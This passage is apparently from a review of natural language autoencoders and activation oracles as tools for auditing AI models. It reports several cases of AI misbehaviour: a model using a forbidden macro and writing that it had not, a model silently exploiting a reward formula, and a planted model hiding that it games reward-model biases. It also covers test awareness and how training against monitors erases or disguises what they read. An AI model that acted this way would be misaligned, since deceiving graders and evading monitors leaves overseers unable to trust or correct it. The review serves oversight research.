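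Many of the specifics may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained *probes*, simple linear readouts, to recover information from the activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered about 18% of the general subject matter but only 6% of specific facts. Claude could see the text when it wrote its summaries, so it could include quotations and names. A verbalizer that learns this style from activations that lack such details will probably make them up.

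To study codes where every fact is known, Dingeto trained small language models on made-up stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads the activation after the first three have appeared and before the last two, so the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94:

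| Detail in the description | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| At the market | No | 0.10 |
| Carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| Finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false details and hardly at all on the true one. Changing "paint" worsens it the most, although the model had not yet reached the activity. The word must therefore carry information about something else.

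Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, across two kinds of story.

This is strong evidence that co-training can produce private codes in fluent English without any incentive to deceive. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the stories have tiny vocabularies and Dingeto trained the verbalizer by repeatedly selecting its best descriptions, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning used for the released NLAs.

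Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors in two released NLAs and tested whether each could use a description to pick out a true account of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the co-trained reconstructor did better when the true account appeared word for word, which suggests that it shared some private conventions with the verbalizer. Private codes therefore seem possible in a full-sized NLA, but training does not necessarily produce them.

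### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Even a description without a code may explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld, in a philosophical argument without experiments, distinguish two parts of a description. Suppose an NLA produces a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The *identifying* part, about the words, may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. An auditor wants the *characterizing* part, about the decision, but replacing that part with a false account of the model's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

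On this view, the deletion experiment does not help, because the deleted claims were all about the source text, not about what the model was doing with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and let it write the second. The description at the line break suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect.

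Šekrst and Geld reply that an edit like this shows that a word picks out a region of activation space that influences the output, but leaves open whether the activation plays the role the description gives it. The arithmetic experiment with Llama supports their caution, since there too a learned map could control an answer through dimensions that the model hardly needed. But the rhyme is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, because the description led to a prediction about the model's behavior that could have failed.

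One proposal is for developers to test a sample of characterizing claims by intervening on the model, list these claims separately from identifying claims, and publish the error rate for the claims that can be checked. That rate would serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that can't be checked.

Denamganaï measured a related gap using about 95 conversations with each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent alternatives that changed one or two of its claims. A reader then ranked the accounts using the NLA's description. The reader's *gain* is 0% if the description helps no more than a randomly shuffled one and 100% if the ranking is perfect.

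For Qwen, readers could tell which conversation a description belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74%, but were much worse at telling the true account from its rivals. With a language model as the reader, the gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers based on a reconstructor had gains of at most 28%, and no significant gain when the true account was paraphrased. These accounts concern the conversation, so the descriptions were often too inaccurate to convey even the facts that Šekrst and Geld would call identifying.

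The descriptions can reveal information in the activations that is absent from the source text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave all copies of the same model identical prompts, none of which contained the secret words, and applied an NLA trained on the original model. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and a word belonging to another copy at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same for each copy, the difference must have come from the activations.

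### Changing the reward

More training does not reliably close these gaps. Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four recipes with three runs each, and tested them throughout 500 training steps. Every test result improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became steadily better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but worse at naming a plausible technique behind an answer to a math problem and at indicating when a passage of prose was written.

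The reconstruction reward rose throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so training replaces them with facts that contribute more. Results on two other tests, one about the age of a blog's author and one about whether a misleading hint had caused an answer, stayed flat after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the activations contain little more information about either.

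The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy as well. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the source text and with four continuations that a language model had written, and give it a score s from 1 to 9. They added

0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

to the reward, enough to account for about half of its variation. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mostly because the descriptions became vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout called it an academic event involving Korean language or culture, at what was likely a university.

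They had more success when they added the accuracy reward only for a final 50 steps. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the average vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Sensitivity to injected concepts fell, but they found no meaningful loss on the other tests. But this reward can check only claims about the text. It doesn't reward or penalize claims about the model's own state, so invented ones may survive.

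Two other versions give the verbalizer more input. One receives activations from 28 layers at once, which made it better at revealing concepts that the model processes early. The other adds a learned average of the activations at earlier positions, which improved its dating of prose passages but had little effect on the other tests.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible loss for a given description is

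2 − 2 · ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. A description that reveals it to be horizontal rules out half of the options. But left and right still average to zero, so the best possible loss is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

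In their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), "right" and "up" are equally likely. The word "horizontal" now lets the reconstructor choose "right", so training rewards it. On all three of their models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information, produced fewer writing faults and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. It did not remove the cause of those claims because, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge, training still rewards a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

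*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system in which one model tries to recover the source text from an activation, rather than describing the activation freely, and another answers questions using only the recovered text. People can compare the recovered text with the original. Training on pairs of better and worse recoveries raised the overall score on Llama-3.1-8B activations from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best rival method. The drawback is that the output describes the input to the model being explained, and only indirectly how that model interpreted it.

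Dingeto concludes that the explained model itself has to change. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims did not work: the reward rose because the sentences changed shape, and a separate audit found no improvement. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors while the explained model is training, and minimizes

(language loss) + w · (error in predicting chosen facts from the activation)

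so that the chosen facts stay easy to read from the activations. In the story experiments, new NLAs then described these facts correctly almost every time, the codes disappeared, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small general language model. Of the words that an NLA's explanations listed as being in the recent text, 44% were there, compared with 6% without RECAP. The share of grounded claims still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, compared with 42 without RECAP, so false wording probably still carried some of the signal. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors.

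RECAP cannot help with a model that has finished training, and it covers only facts that someone chose in advance. A fact can also be easy to read from an activation without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation where these facts were stored, the model's behavior hardly changed.

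## Using optimized explanations in AI oversight

How accurate an explanation has to be depends on how people use it. If an auditor only uses a description of an activation to decide what to investigate, a mistake does little harm because a search of the training data or an experiment will reveal it. If the auditor cites the description as evidence for a finding, the description should be much less likely to appear when the finding is false. Descriptions can support certifying a model as safe only if they would have revealed dangerous behavior. Developers could also train a model so that its explanations look better, and the explanations would then have to stay accurate as training changes the model to make them look better.

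Demand for such tools is rising because many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Suggesting what to investigate

When a description is used only as a lead to check, an artifact or a hidden code wastes time but does little other harm. If one lead in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, a discovery takes about ten hours, which may still be worthwhile.

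Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included a case in which early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The descriptions named the language of the eventual answer long before the switch, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. In the Russian conversation, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's text. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

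The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data like this. The discovery confirms their guess about the data, but only retraining without these examples would directly test whether the examples caused the language switching. The discovery also doesn't show that the descriptions were faithful, since an invented description could have led the researchers to the same data by luck.

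In another case from the same audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result.

The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each of a model's internal features contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this timing to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive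 anyone. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic, but it does not test their interpretation of the model's intentions, which matters more to an auditor.

### Supporting a finding

A description's weight as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(description appears | finding is true) / P(description appears | finding is false)

Suppose an NLA mentions a safety test in 20% of the conversations in which a model has recognized one, and in 1% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds that the model has recognized a test by 20, so an auditor who initially put the probability at 20% should raise it to about 83%. A hidden code could make this calculation wrong. If the word "evaluation" had come to stand for multiple-choice questions, it would appear in the explanations for every multiple-choice exam, whether or not the model had recognized a test. An artifact could also cause an error if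 some unusual kind of activation happened to trigger the word.

Anthropic has used NLAs in this way to look for *unverbalized evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test without writing that it does. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

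Researchers cannot directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions suggest test awareness and tested whether the rate changes when it should. For each conversation, they took activations at 50 random points in the model's responses, and counted the conversation as test-aware if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of the 50 resulting descriptions. The grading model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

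Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often its explanations suggest that the model suspects a test, during evaluations and in real use. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations.

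They also changed the activations directly. They computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added or removed that direction while the model ran. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the rate and removing it lowered the rate.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

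All three results fit the claim that the NLA detects awareness of being tested, but each leaves room for doubt. Adding a direction for "this is a test" shows that the NLA can read that direction, but not that the direction was present beforehand. Removing it is more informative, because on three evaluations where the model sometimes voiced suspicion, removing more of the direction lowered both the NLA's measure and how often the model voiced suspicion. The other two comparisons change the text as well as the model's likely beliefs. Exam questions are recognizable from their wording, so an NLA that recovers enough of the text might recognize a benchmark even if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains, though they think that giving it a single activation limits this.

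The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would flag about 5% of ordinary conversations, and 200 would flag about 18%. The measure can also detect too little. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 points covered little of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

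Readouts of a model's internal state now contribute to published safety figures. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of conversations the score was at least 6, meaning that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Estimating that requires comparing the model's behavior with and without the suspicion of being tested, and a readout cannot replace this comparison.

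Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader.

To study this kind of reasoning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty, and used the edit to alter the model's activation at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than a random alteration did. The edit concerned only the reward, so this is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained the word the model went on to write. But small changes to the prompt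 altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. It also tested a different model from the one that used the macro.

### Answers guessed from nearby text

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it, for example, what secret word the model is hiding. Its training includes answering questions with known answers and predicting the text just before or after the point an activation came from. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, the oracles found a secret word that a fine-tuned model had learned to hint at, even though they had only trained on activations from the model before fine-tuning.

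Results have been worse on tests designed to rule out easier ways of getting the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, found that the released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes came from *text inversion*, which means recovering some of the nearby text from the activation and paraphrasing it. The oracles could do this because they had learned to predict nearby text. If the text just before an activation mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle can answer "the model is unsure about modular arithmetic" without having detected any uncertainty.

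The paper describes three tasks in which nearby text could not help the oracles, and they performed at or near chance on all three. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, an oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. It could not reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user and then rationalized the change. It also failed to identify what information a puzzle was missing. In one version of this test, the researchers found identical snippets of reasoning about complete and incomplete problems, so only the model's internal state could differ. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases.

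An oracle's answer can also come from its own training rather than from the model it is meant to explain. This appeared to be the source of most of the answer when researchers asked about topics that Chinese models avoid. In a subtler case that Anthropic describes, a model may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference itself and attribute it to the model.

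The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For example, they could detect a small change made to a model's activations before it visibly affected the model's text. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, another ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that better-chosen training data produced modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invention. Oracles that received activations from several layers reached a lower training loss but did not do much better on later tests, so training loss was again a poor guide to usefulness.

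An NLA receives no question that could hint at the answer an auditor expects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this gives its claims more weight, and that it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to the user's supposed Russian background. In their tests of oracles, changing the wording of a question shifted scores by up to 10% either way. Text inversion can still occur without a question, since NLAs also copy some of their source text.

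### What a clean result is worth

To certify a model as safe, developers need to know how often the tool would miss a problem. A hidden code is especially dangerous here, because an ordinary phrase could stand for something that would alarm a reader who knew the code. An artifact could also make the tool give the same harmless description whenever it receives an unfamiliar kind of activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured something close to a miss rate, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided recommending doctors.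 An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the common motive behind these behaviors, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without one found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response referred to known biases of reward models. These answers are known to be right because researchers had planted the motive.

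Several details make the result less general. The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents, so it could have drawn on them directly. This makes it harder to tell how much of its output came from the activations, although anyone auditing their own model would start from a similar copy. The researchers also chose a layer in which earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the motive behind them, and someone investigating an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found.

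The important figure for certification is the failure rate, which was at least 85%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the tool finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean audit lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 2%, but repeated runs of the same NLA are not independent, because they share its blind spots.

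A certificate would also have to cover reasoning that a model does not write down. In 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs reveal such reasoning, using about 900 competition math problems and released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, and the researchers examined the NLAs' descriptions of the last activation before the answer. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For these correct answers, 76% of the descriptions for Gemma and 60% for Llama contained at least a hint of a step that could have led to the answer, but only 16% for each model resembled a coherent line of reasoning. Among the descriptions for each model's 78 wrong answers, one for Gemma and none for Llama resembled a coherent line of reasoning.

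Even those hints may be guesses. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten inventions let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real description did, although a single invention usually did worse. In one case, a description seemed to identify Gemma's mistake, and an edit that removed the mistake led Gemma to the right answer. But the equivalent edit from a different problem also produced the right answer 17% of the time. The models may also do little reasoning of this kind, which would leave little to reveal. These experiments did not test the NLAs that Anthropic trained for its own larger models.

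Bazzani and Mossing tested a question closer to an auditor's concerns: whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a symbol next to the correct option, then one with the symbol next to a wrong option. They then removed the hint and checked whether the answer changed, so the test depends on what the model would have done without the hint rather than on what the text contains. Results on this test stayed flat after early training, and their improvements to the NLA did not change them. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behavior.

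Compute also limits how much of a conversation an NLA can describe. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce this work by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one position, but it made invented facts easier to detect as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the passage containing the invention. An auditor who does not know what to look for therefore cannot know whether to average, or over how many tokens.

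Some information may never appear in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a secret trigger that changes its behavior. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

### Training a model against its explanations

Most of the methods described so far keep the explained model fixed. If developers instead reward the model for having explanations that look accurate or harmless, it can change in ways that improve the score without improving its behavior.

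Suppose an activation contains two numbers, (3, 1), and the reconstructor can recover only the first from the description. It rebuilds the activation as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Training the explained model to reduce this error can change its activation to (3, 0). The error is then zero, and the same description looks complete because the model no longer stores the second number there.

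Dingeto found this effect in the small language models from the story experiments. At every strength tested, training that pulled activations toward their own reconstructions removed facts that a probe could previously recover, yet the models predicted text as well as before. Newly trained probes could not recover the facts either, so the training had erased them from the activations rather than changing how they were stored.

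Dingeto also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning led it to hide its cheating instead of becoming honest, and Bailey and colleagues (2024), who found that optimization can disguise activations from monitors that read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that the readability of written reasoning may be fragile, and advise developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The same concern applies to explanations of activations, though there is less direct evidence about them. Developers could cause a milder version of the problem without training against a monitor if they discarded every version of a model with worrying readouts and released the first one that looked clean.

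An artifact or hidden code does more damage here than in an ordinary audit because training can reinforce it. If a quirk produces a harmless-looking description, training can move the model toward activations that trigger the quirk. The story experiments showed that training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together can produce private codes. If the explained model is trained too, it can also adapt to those codes.

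RECAP avoids some of this because the facts it keeps readable come from the text and stay the same however the activations change. Dingeto tested it on Pythia-160M with an attacker who replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word normally causes. A separate probe on the activation still ranked false words as more suspicious than true ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained without RECAP. The protection was again limited to the chosen words, and the attacker could edit only the text, not the activations. Dingeto also acknowledges that a model could move its computation away from the part the probe reads.

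### How far to rely on these tools

Supporters can point out that no alternative is obviously better. A model's written reasoning can leave out what matters, and asking the model directly works only if it answers honestly. An NLA is rewarded for capturing the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it may report accurately even when the model would lie. NLAs can also reveal information that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a prose passage and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Together with the faulty training data and the planted motive, this is a good argument for using NLAs in every serious audit, where missing a problem may do far more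 harm than following a false lead.

The opposing argument is that these tools are least reliable where people need them most. Readers can check a claim about the text against the text, but they usually can't check a claim about the model's intentions that way, and it comes from the same system that invents quotations. Šekrst and Geld compare this to the problem with written reasoning, where people mistake text that was trained to accompany a process for a report of that process. They also compare it to people's explanations of their own actions, which can differ from the real causes. They think NLAs bring back the problem they were meant to solve. Even the result with Qwen has a less favorable side. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same three attributes much more accurately from the text alone than Qwen did, so an auditor with a stronger model may gain little from the activations.

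The case for using optimized explanations to find leads is convincing, and the objections hardly affect it. The objections are much more serious when the explanations are used for certification, where nobody has shown a low miss rate, or as training targets. Using them as evidence for a particular finding raises an intermediate level of concern, and the value of that evidence depends on how well other possible reasons for the result have been ruled out.

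Several checks should be acceptable to both sides:

- Confirm the finding with a method that does not use the description, such as a search of the training data or an experiment on the model's behavior. Anthropic says that it tries to do this before fully trusting a result.
- Give a capable model the same text without the activations. If it reaches the same conclusion, the activations have not been shown to add anything. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a similar test that removes the activations from the oracle's input, along with tasks that nearby text cannot solve.
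- Replace the reconstructor with one that has not trained on the verbalizer's descriptions, to expose private codes. For explanations that select words or features, STRIPE-X serves a similar purpose.
- When editing a description changes the model's behavior, try edits from unrelated cases too. For learned maps between activations and variables, repeat the search on a network with random weights.
- Run the tool where the suspected problem is known to be absent. Bazzani and Mossing did this for invented facts and found false alarms in about 1% of descriptions.
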